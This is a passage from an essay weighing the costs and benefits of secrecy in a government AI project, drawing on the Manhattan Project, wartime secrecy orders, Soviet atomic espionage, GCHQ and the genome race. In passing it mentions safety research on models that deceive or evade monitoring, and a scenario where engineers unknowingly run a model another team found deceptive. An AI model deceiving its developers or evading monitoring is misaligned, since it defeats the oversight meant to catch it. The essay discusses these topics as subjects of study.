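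Real leaks are correlated, because an intelligence officer may recruit a group of friends, or an unpopular decision may anger a whole team. If the 1,000 people form 200 groups of five, and the members of each group either all leak or all keep quiet, the average number of leakers stays at one a year, but the chance of any leak falls from 63 to 18 per cent. When a leak does happen, five people talk. If they come from five different compartments, the project loses half its secrets at once. A single administrator who can open every compartment's files could leak everything.

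Each person's 0.1 per cent chance of leaking also depends on the project's own rules. Monitoring should deter some leakers, but frustration with the rules could produce others. If low morale doubled everyone's chance of leaking to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people would rise to 86 per cent.

### Safety research may slow down more

Braun thinks that strict security could slow safety research more than capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Few general theories explain how to make an advanced AI system reliable, so safety researchers mostly experiment on the models themselves. They test how a model responds to a training method, or search for ways it could evade monitoring. By safety research, Braun means work on control (preventing a model from doing harm even if its goals conflict with its developers'), monitoring, and scalable oversight (finding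 ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves).

Researchers who study deception in models need the strongest model available, because a weaker one may not be capable of the deception they are looking for. They also need what Braun calls wide access, in which many people can run many kinds of experiment. Security staff want to prevent wide access because every additional person and every unusual experiment gives a thief another opportunity. Capabilities researchers can often test an idea on small models and estimate how it will work on larger ones, so they could do much of their work without touching the most secret model.

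The difference may be smaller than Braun suggests. Capabilities researchers also want the newest model, both as an assistant and as the starting point for the next one. A state project could put a safety team inside the compartment that holds the newest model, and the team could then retrain the model and examine its inner workings. Few outside academics can do either with a leading company's best model. But the team would be small, and its members would have trouble getting a second opinion.

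In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that in a secret project only a few dozen people would check whether the latest AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of leaders would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He would prefer developers to keep the weights secret but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Developers would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the model does not endanger the public. He estimates that these changes would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

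Kokotajlo's range is reasonable as a headcount, since going from three dozen people to 10,000 is a nearly 280-fold increase. But headcount is a poor measure here, because thirty people who can retrain a model may find faults that 10,000 people could not find by asking it questions. Kokotajlo once opposed this kind of openness because he expected it to intensify the race between developers. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn of the project's progress whether or not the American public does. If he is wrong about either, openness would do more harm than he expects.

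Slower safety research delays a state project only if its leaders wait for the results. If they proceed without the results, they avoid the delay but take a greater risk. Braun would accept the delay, because he considers lost speed a minimal sacrifice for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. He doesn't want his list to discourage anyone from adopting strict security.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

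No study appears to have measured how much compartments slow an AI lab. But economists have measured what happened to other researchers when secrecy or war cut them off from one another's work.

In 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor under such an order could not get a patent or disclose the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, for roughly one in 25 applications. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other fields. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders.

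Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead compared secret patents from early and late in the war, setting each against ordinary patents from the same field and year. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for about five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He also checked about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, and found no similar pattern.

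Secrecy delayed the grant of patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by an average of about two and a half years. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. Patent examiners added most citations at that time, so a citation shows that someone later invented something closely related, but not that they had read the earlier patent. The gap was clearest in patents filed three to four years after the secret ones, then faded. Gross concludes that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas.

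The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts reacted most. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 or 1946.

The policy did keep secrets. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders were ending.

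The results apply only loosely to compartments inside one project. A secrecy order stopped the flow of information, but it also took away an inventor's patent and customers, and Gross cannot fully separate these effects. A researcher on a government salary doesn't lose a market when her work becomes secret. The orders also kept an invention from almost everyone, whereas managers in a compartmented project can share a summary with other teams.

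The closest comparison is with the firms that did wartime research for the government. Their inventions were secret too, but Gross found no detectable effect on later citations. These firms could ask permission to share an invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had a government customer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that secrecy does less damage when people have a workable way to ask for exceptions. The contractors differed from other firms in several ways, and Gross may have missed a small effect.

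In a summary of the study for the policy site VoxEU, Gross also points out that secrecy can benefit a firm, because its competitors lose information as well. A state project that published nothing would withhold useful results from its private rival. Separating the project's own teams would add to this advantage only by making its leaks smaller.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

War divided the scientific world in 1914 into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. Before the war, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

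Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, examined how this affected research by combining worldwide lists of university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably didn't know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism.

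The study then compares scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, unlike American biologists, had relied heavily on foreign work. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. The study also found that neither deaths among scientists nor chemists' involvement in weapons work could explain the result.

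Losing access to the best work did the most harm. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. More productive scientists also lost far more papers than less productive ones.

A researcher in a compartmented AI project would be far less isolated than a biochemist in 1917. She could read all the public literature, request summaries from other teams and talk to the people in her own compartment. A delay of a week or two is also much shorter than 500 days. The 30 per cent figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of the project's slowdown. It is also based on counts of papers, which a secret AI project may not write at all.

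The finding about the very best work applies better to a state AI project. Leading AI developers now keep many of their best methods secret, so the most useful results for a researcher in the project may be unpublished ones from colleagues. Compartments restrict access to those results, so they could do considerable harm even if they blocked only a small fraction of everything a researcher might read. The project's strongest researchers might lose the most.

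### When separation helps

Some separation could make researchers more productive. People in a compartment get fewer messages, attend fewer meetings with other departments and have less reason to change direction when another team announces an exciting result. Neither study measured this benefit, but many researchers already give up some contact with colleagues to get it, by working from home or turning off their notifications.

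Talking to brilliant colleagues may also matter less than people assume. Iaria and colleagues cite several studies in which star scientists did not seem to raise the output of others in their department. But stars do affect their coauthors and attract other good scientists to their universities. If the same is true in AI, a project might lose little by stopping casual conversation between departments, as long as it circulated important results quickly and let close collaborators work together.

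Separate teams can also avoid copying each other's mistakes. Suppose a problem has several possible solutions, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. If three teams follow the same fashionable approach, the project has a 30 per cent chance of success, compared with 66 per cent if they try three different approaches whose chances are independent. Separating the teams doesn't guarantee that they will choose differently, because they may have learned the field from the same papers. An open project can also get this benefit by assigning a different approach to each team.

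After the war split scientists into two camps in 1914, the titles of their papers became less alike, which suggests that the camps were pursuing different questions. The scientists who lost access to the most foreign research also introduced fewer new scientific concepts, measured by new words in their papers' titles. Isolation therefore doesn't seem to have made them more original, though some of the variety in their questions may have been useful.

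Even repeating a failed experiment has some value. If a team wrongly rejects a good idea one time in five, two teams testing it independently will both reject it only one time in 25. In an open project, the second team might hear about the first failure and never try. A manager can get this benefit without permanent compartments by choosing a few important ideas, giving each to two teams and keeping the teams apart until both have finished. Someone then has to see both results, which is difficult under the strictest need-to-know rules.

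## What did secrecy cost the Manhattan Project, and did it keep the secret?

The Manhattan Project is a closer match for a state AI project than wartime patents or the scientific boycotts of the First World War. A government employed the scientists, compartmentalised their work and told them to hurry. The project had about 125,000 workers at its peak and cost $2 billion, which the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts at a little under 1 per cent of American spending on the Second World War. Germany and Japan learned of the bomb only when it fell on Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had received a description of it about six weeks before the first test.

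### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge in September 1942. The civilian committees that had previously run the research already used clearances and compartments, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The army extended compartments from the laboratories to almost everything else. Engineers split up factory blueprints so that no one could work out a plant's purpose from their part. Equipment orders barred firms from making and assembling an item in the same place. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

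Groves later called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He wrote that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and ...". He also thought the rule made people more efficient, because it made them "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, and scientists could satisfy their curiosity elsewhere.

Groves applied the rule to politicians too, holding that members of Congress had no right to the secret merely because of their office. The war secretary and his colleagues briefed the leaders of the House of Representatives only in February 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next year and officials could no longer hide the money in the army's general budget. The secrecy therefore protected Groves from some of the scrutiny that other expensive programmes faced, as well as from spies.

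Scientists in different laboratories still needed each other's results, so Groves negotiated what they could share. In June 1943 he agreed terms with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor research in Chicago. The two laboratories could exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Scientists who needed something outside the agreement applied to Groves or his district engineer.

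The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project, and says that nobody could travel between sites without his permission. This made him a bottleneck, but because he was responsible for both secrecy and speed, he could quickly decide to give up some of one for the other. A security officer who would be blamed for a leak but not credited for a faster bomb would have had little reason to approve an exception.

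Groves made the largest of these trades when he hired Oppenheimer, who had given money to causes the Communist Party supported and whose wife and brother were former members. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves recalled his security officers reporting that they "could not and would not clear him". Oppenheimer ran the laboratory for months on an interim clearance until Groves ordered a full one in July 1943, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". At a 1954 hearing, Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the stricter postwar law. A state AI project that followed modern clearance rules might have to reject an essential scientist with similar ties.

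### Open discussion behind a fence

Groves also wanted compartments inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who had come as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 after about a month. He wrote that the policy meant attempting "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". According to Robert Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Oppenheimer never managed to replace him and had to rely on scientists with little administrative experience or administrators with no scientific background.

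The next month, Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium, which the physicist Hans Bethe had suggested. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the colloquium for the sake of morale but forbade discussion of other laboratories' work or of production schedules. The laboratory's leaders also obtained a letter in which President Roosevelt asked the staff to take every precaution.

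At the colloquium, a group leader would describe the group's progress and then the problems it couldn't solve. Ben Diven, a physicist who attended, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that useful ideas often came from people with no connection to the group. The meetings were open to several hundred scientific staff, but not to everyone on the site. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, said Oppenheimer encouraged staff to talk to anyone in the laboratory who could help.

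The army heavily guarded this community's perimeter. The Department of Energy's *Military Police* describes an outer fence around the whole town and an inner one, nine and a half feet high, around the technical area. The military police had no security clearances, so once the inner fence was complete, they could pass it only to escort an uncleared visitor. Officials also read the residents' mail. Los Alamos therefore kept strict secrecy towards the outside world but allowed fairly free discussion inside, and some current designs for a state AI project copy this combination.

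The historian David Kaiser, in the same Atomic Heritage Foundation programme, credits the colloquium with making success possible. Nobody can test this, because there was no similar laboratory without a colloquium to compare with Los Alamos. But the laboratory did have to change direction suddenly in 1944, when measurements showed that a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium from the reactors. That August, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The first test took place less than a year later. Explosives experts, metallurgists and theorists had to solve the problem together, and it would have been hard to decide in advance what each group needed to know.

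### Eighteen months, or none

The most famous estimate of how much secrecy delayed the bomb comes from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American effort. He told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. He said scientists had failed to put two and two together and see that they could produce enough uranium-235, the kind of uranium the bomb needed, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". He also thought important matters leaked through the compartments anyway.

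Szilard was not a neutral witness, since he had fought with Groves for years and Groves had looked for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* includes a letter accusing him of failing to cooperate wholeheartedly on security. People also usually apply his claim to the wrong period. In 1941, American officials accepted that a uranium bomb was practical, largely because of British calculations, so most of the delay he described came before Groves arrived.

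A better-documented incident from 1941 partly supports him. The British sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, who locked them in his safe without showing them to the other members. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he visited that August. This may have delayed the work by months, though Briggs was also slow and cautious by temperament. Even if the insight had come 18 months earlier, the bomb would not have arrived 18 months earlier unless the government had also built the factories sooner.

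Less hostile colleagues described less serious harm. In December 1942, Compton wanted more people exempted from compartmentalization. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried in 1943 that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos were too strict. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in 1945 that the army's officers had to be unrelenting, but thought this caused "the loss of precious time". None of these men quantified the loss.

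A 1946 report on the wartime scientific effort, which Arvin Quist quotes in *Security Classification of Information*, judged secrecy more harshly. It argued that enemy scientists had often discovered the secret techniques for themselves, so American secrecy mostly slowed American production. The report was judging wartime science in general, and much of what it said fits radar better than the bomb, which Germany and Japan never came close to building.

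Groves had some evidence that keeping workers ignorant could help production. His district engineer, Kenneth Nichols, later described a contest at the electromagnetic plant between young local women, who knew only how to keep certain dials within set limits, and physicists who understood the machines. The women produced more uranium; the physicists kept stopping to find out why a dial had moved. Stanley Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) presents the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. Most of the project's workers built or ran factories, and compartments probably did little harm there, because someone had already decided what each worker should do.

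But the clearest example of a dangerous gap in knowledge comes from the women's plant. If enough enriched uranium is gathered in one place, it starts a chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation that can kill everyone nearby. Much less uranium is needed when it is dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, described how secrecy made the uranium plant at Oak Ridge dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution without knowing that they would have to handle it differently once it was enriched. Their superiors knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and kept below that amount, but they didn't know that a smaller amount was dangerous in water. Feynman inspected the plant and found dangerous quantities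 stored close together. Oppenheimer told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and engineers redesigned the storage.

The hazard Feynman described was real, although he tended to embellish his stories. In 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at the same plant and exposed eight workers to radiation. During the war, compartmentalization had separated the workers in danger from the people who knew about it, and the project avoided an accident because a visitor happened to notice the hazard. An AI project could have a similar problem if engineers ran a model without knowing that another team had found it deceptive.

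### A small force with 400,000 people to check

The counterintelligence unit under Groves grew within a year from 25 officers and 137 enlisted men to 148 officers and 161 enlisted men, according to Lori Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016). Its agents worked from 11 branch offices and posed as electricians, gamblers and hotel clerks. Los Alamos had up to 495 military police, and Oak Ridge and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, each had a company of up to 190.

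Those figures add up to fewer than 1,200 people, or about 1 per cent of the peak workforce. They leave out the civilian guards, who were numerous at the factories, and help from the FBI. There seems to be no published total for the security budget, but if each of the 1,200 cost $5,000 a year, a generous sum in the 1940s, the total would have been $6 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of the project's final bill. Guards and investigators were cheap compared with the main work, as they are in a modern AI project.

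Tagg credits the unit's chief with 400,000 background investigations. If all 309 agents had done nothing else for three years, each would have had to finish more than one every working day. Even with other agencies sharing the work, most of the checks must have been brief searches of records, and Groves did not wait for more thorough ones.

Manhattan Project investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. These figures come from a declassified project history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, several clergymen in the American South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in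 Chicago. No investigation established that enemy agents had sabotaged anything. When someone drove nails into electric cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

### Four spies and what they knew

Counterintelligence agents did find some Soviet spies during the war. In 1943 they identified employees of the Berkeley radiation laboratory who were passing information to Communist Party members, and the laboratory dismissed them. In 1944 the FBI uncovered a Soviet agent with contacts at the Chicago laboratory. One dismissed employee, an army reservist, had taken classified papers to his new post in northern Canada, where security officers recovered them from his baggage.

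The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that the official history written that year expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from getting out. But its writers knew only about the spies who had been caught, and four undetected spies did more damage.

| Spy | What he could reach | How he passed vetting | When he was found |
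|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, German-born physicist | Uranium separation, then the design of the plutonium bomb | The British government vouched for him, and Groves accepted its word | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall, American physicist | Implosion experiments at Los Alamos | He was 18, with almost no past to investigate | FBI identified him in 1950; public learned in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass, army machinist | Parts for the explosives that squeezed the plutonium | A routine check missed his membership of the Young Communist League | Arrested in June 1950 |
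| George Koval, army radiation-safety specialist | Buildings throughout Oak Ridge, then a plant in Ohio that made part of the bomb's trigger | He was born in Iowa, and nobody discovered that he had lived in the Soviet Union for eight years | FBI investigated him in the 1950s, after he had left; public learned in 2007 |

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading old Soviet cables. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass. Fuchs had been helping the Soviets since 1941, when he worked on the British bomb project, though the National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945. The government never charged Hall, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy at Los Alamos, an army technician named Oscar Seborer,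 more than 70 years after he left.

These men's jobs gave them access to secrets even without the colloquium, though most of them worked at the one site with open discussion. Fuchs calculated how implosion would behave, so he needed the bomb's most important secret for his work, and Hall worked on experiments to test implosion. Stricter compartments might have denied them some details, but not the central idea. Greenglass, a machinist, was not eligible for the colloquium but still supplied crude sketches of what his workshop made. The strict compartments at Oak Ridge gave little protection against Koval, because his job measuring radiation required him to go wherever there was radiation.

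Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other. Either man's reports might have been a trick, so both sets were more useful because Moscow could compare them.

### How much time did the theft save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design.

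In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years, and most later estimates are close to his. In 1951 Soviet physicists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful, which is good evidence that they could have built one without espionage.

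Historians who think the theft saved less time emphasise uranium. However well the Soviets understood the bomb, they couldn't test one until they had mined uranium, built a reactor and made enough plutonium. Suppose making the plutonium takes four years, and designing the bomb takes five years without spies and two with them. If both happen at the same time, the spies cut three years from the design work but shorten the whole project by only one year, from five to four.

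Those who think spying saved the Soviets more time point out that the spies also supplied information about production. Fuchs had worked on separating uranium, and reports from America and Britain helped to persuade Soviet leaders that the project was worth starting. Nobody can say how quickly Stalin would have acted without those reports. The physicist Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapon design, recalled that uranium captured in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, so the seizure may have saved nearly as much time as all the spying.

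### The Soviet project

In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Beria then headed the NKVD, the ministry that ran the Soviet police and prison camps. The scientists who designed the weapon lived in a closed town that officials removed from maps, and they needed permission to leave. Prisoners did much of the construction. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, was for a long time almost the only physicist allowed to see the stolen documents, and he sometimes presented their contents as his own ideas. Beria feared disinformation, so teams of physicists repeated American calculations and measurements, often without knowing that the Americans had already made them.

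This was slower than giving everyone the documents. The Soviets took 48 months from the start of their crash programme to their first test, while the Americans took 34 months from Groves's appointment. The extra 14 months could be due to the secrecy, the shortage of uranium or the destruction left by the German invasion, and there is no good way to separate their effects. In November 1955, three years after the first American test of a modern hydrogen bomb, the Soviets tested their own, which owed much less to spies than their first atomic bomb did.

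Quist cites an American panel that blamed Soviet secrecy for duplicated work, the slow spread of new ideas and errors that outside reviewers would have caught. The panel may be right about Soviet science as a whole, but the bomb project could still have succeeded because it had first claim on the country's uranium, factories and physicists. A government can make up for a slow method by taking people and materials from everyone else, and Beria had no competitor inside the country who could take them first.

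### Why AI is a different race

Groves had no private rival either. When Condon left Los Alamos, he returned to Westinghouse, which had no bomb project. A physicist who disliked the rules could refuse to help but could not build the same weapon faster for another employer. A researcher who leaves a state AI project may be able to build the same technology faster for a private rival, which would then benefit from the state project's slowdown.

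The government also controlled the scarce material. Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge took 63 per cent of the project's budget and three quarters of its workers, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, and no company could have bought the enriched uranium. Private labs already own or rent the chips that frontier models need. Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still had to produce the plutonium. A stolen training method, by contrast, reduces the number of chips a rival needs, and stolen weights let it skip the training. Theft from an AI project could therefore save the thief proportionally more time than the atomic spies saved the Soviets. That is a reason for stricter secrecy, although competition from a private rival is a reason for looser rules.

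Groves's rule also depended on a fixed goal, and it worked best when the method was settled too. Once physicists had chosen a way to separate uranium, managers could divide the task into jobs and decide what each person needed to know. This was much harder at Los Alamos, where the method was still uncertain. In AI research the goal changes too, because each model is mainly a step towards the next one. The war also ended three years into the project. Researchers may tolerate censored letters and a fenced town until a war is won, but an AI project could go on for much longer without a victory to end it.

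In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She agrees that both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility, such as a president who can launch nuclear weapons or a chief executive who can release a model. But once a model is released, people anywhere can use it for their own purposes and cause harm, and she quotes two other experts who see nothing comparable in the nuclear world. She wants the US government to have the time and room to deal with these threats, which a race to finish first would not provide.

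Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) traces American nuclear secrecy to physicists who chose to withhold their own papers in 1940. Officials improvised the rest during the war, and much of what they improvised became permanent. A state AI project might find its emergency rules equally hard to remove.

Aschenbrenner thinks the analogy is useful, and in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* he relies on an episode from before Groves's time. In 1939 and 1940, Szilard was the leading advocate of secrecy among American physicists. Most of them resisted, but when Enrico Fermi's measurements showed in 1940 that graphite could work in a reactor, they did not publish the result. German scientists got poor results with graphite and turned to heavy water, which was so hard to obtain that they never completed a working reactor. Withholding that one paper may have helped delay the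 German effort.

Some historians doubt the story, arguing that the German army knew that pure graphite would work but considered it too expensive. The Americans also understood the problem better than the Germans because their physicists consulted chemists, who knew that traces of boron were spoiling the graphite. Szilard was consistent in wanting to keep results from the Germans and let American scientists share them. A project with strong security against outsiders and few internal barriers would have done both.

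Aschenbrenner also argues that America is better off keeping 90 per cent of its research speed, and its secrets, than working at full speed and having everything stolen. The atomic case suggests the choice is harder than that. The Soviets stole the most important design and still needed four years to build a bomb, so the leak did not erase the American lead. But they spent much of that time making plutonium, and a thief with a copied model and enough chips would not face a similar wait.

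The value of secrecy also depends on how long the race will last. In 1945 a committee under Tolman advised Groves on which of the project's secrets to release. According to Quist, it concluded that there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that doing so would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty years. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years, as Aschenbrenner does, can accept this reasoning and still favour secrecy. If decisive systems take much longer, the same reasoning favours the private lab that kept its researchers talking.

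## What happened when secret programmes had open or private rivals?

The Manhattan Project had no company racing it to build the atomic bomb, but several other secret programmes had competitors who published their results, sold them or worked for a different part of the government. None of these contests closely matches a race between a state AI project and a private lab, but they show how some secret teams wasted a lead and others worked very fast.

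### Seven years ahead at GCHQ

GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart of the American NSA. In the 1960s it was looking for a cheaper way to distribute keys, the secret numbers that two people need to read each other's coded messages. Each key had to reach both people by courier or some other safe route, and a large army needed enormous numbers of keys.

In 1987, James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protects government communications, wrote an account of what happened next. He had assumed, like everyone else, that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Then he read a wartime paper by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. As Schneier (1998) retells it in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the paper proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the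 noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise they had added.

Ellis realised that the receiver could take part in the encryption. He recalled wondering in bed one night whether such a system was possible, and proving in a few minutes that it was. His report of January 1970 called the idea "non-secret encryption" but did not describe a practical way to do it, and nobody at GCHQ found one for almost four years.

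Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician, joined the agency in September 1973, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in about half an hour. In his scheme, the receiver secretly chooses two prime numbers and announces their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so the product is 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that cubing the transmitted number and dividing by 15 will leave the original number as the remainder. Eight cubed is 512, which leaves 2. An eavesdropper could easily find the primes in this example, but no computer of the 1970s could have found two primes of a hundred digits each from their product.

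Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, discovered a related method in 1974. He did not circulate the final version until August 1976, because he had begun to doubt the whole theory and could not prove that the method was secure. That November, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same basic idea. By the following spring, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found a more general version of Cocks's scheme, now known as RSA.

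GCHQ had the idea of public-key encryption nearly seven years before anyone published it, and a working method more than three years before RSA. It made little use of either. Computers were too slow to run the method in most of the equipment that might have used it, and an open organisation would have been held back just as much. Open researchers also found uses that GCHQ had missed. Schneier mentions digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, the ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper are the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. When Diffie asked Ellis about the earlier work, Ellis told him that "you people made much more of it than we did" (*So who invented public key encryption?*, 2019).

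GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from the concept to a working method of encryption, while the open researchers took about five months. Luck played a large part in both cases, and Diffie and Hellman's paper already included a practical way for two people to agree on a key. But GCHQ answered Ellis's question once the right mathematician saw it, and publication let thousands of mathematicians see the same question at once.

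There is no sign that the Americans learned anything from GCHQ. Diffie accepted that the two groups had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ therefore lost its lead without a leak. A state AI project could lose its lead on an algorithmic insight in the same way if the idea was short and a private lab was working on the same problem.

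Ellis defended the secrecy in his 1987 account, arguing that most sciences gain their value through publication, whereas cryptography is worth most when adversaries know as little as possible about it. GCHQ may have benefited from the secrecy, because it also intercepts other countries' messages and did not want to help them improve their codes. On that view, seven years in which nobody else had the method were a success, even though GCHQ barely used it. A state AI project could take the same view of an insight it wanted to keep from others, but it would still fall behind a lab that was building on the same idea.

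The inventors also lost most of the credit because of the secrecy. Ellis died on 25 November 1997, and Cocks described the work in a public lecture on 18 December. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography* notes that by then public recognition had gone to the people who rediscovered it. GCHQ released Ellis's two original papers only in 2016, 46 years after he wrote them, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

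### The open government and the secretive company

In the race to read the human genome, the government-backed project published its results while its private rival withheld its own. The Human Genome Project, a mostly publicly funded effort led by the United States and Britain, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, later named Celera, to read the genome in three years at a fraction of the cost.

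The public project involved about 20 centres in six countries. In 1996 its leaders had agreed to put new stretches of the genome online within 24 hours, where anyone, including Celera, could use them. Celera had a few hundred staff, sold subscriptions to its own data and restricted what users could do with it.

Machines could read only a few hundred letters of DNA at a time, and the genome is about three billion letters long. The public centres divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then broke up and read each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to reassemble it. According to its 2001 paper, Celera combined its own fragments, which covered the genome about five times, with public data that covered it nearly three more times, so more than a third of the material came from the public project. Scientists on the public side argued that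 Celera could not have assembled the genome without the public data, which Celera denied.

Celera's announcement also sped up the public project. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its support within days, and the project brought its deadline forward and concentrated the work in five large centres. But in May 2000 the project still had no good way to join its fragments. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California whose supervisor had recently joined the project, wrote a program to do this in about a month. The program produced its first assembly on 22 June, three days before Celera completed its own.

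President Clinton declared the result a tie on 26 June 2000. The public project finished a much more accurate version in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule. Celera gave up selling its genome data and put it in the public domain in 2005.

The economist Heidi Williams used the race to measure how restricting information affects later research. Celera restricted the use of about 1,700 of roughly 28,000 genes for up to two years, but each became free to use once the public project had sequenced it too. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, counted the scientific papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

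Comparing Celera's genes with those that were public from the start could mislead, because the public centres may have sequenced the most medically interesting genes first, leaving Celera with the less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed individual genes before and after their restrictions ended, and compared genes freed earlier with those freed later.

She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended. Scientists who start on one gene build up methods, materials and unanswered questions about it, so a delay of a year or two can lead them to work on something else for much longer.

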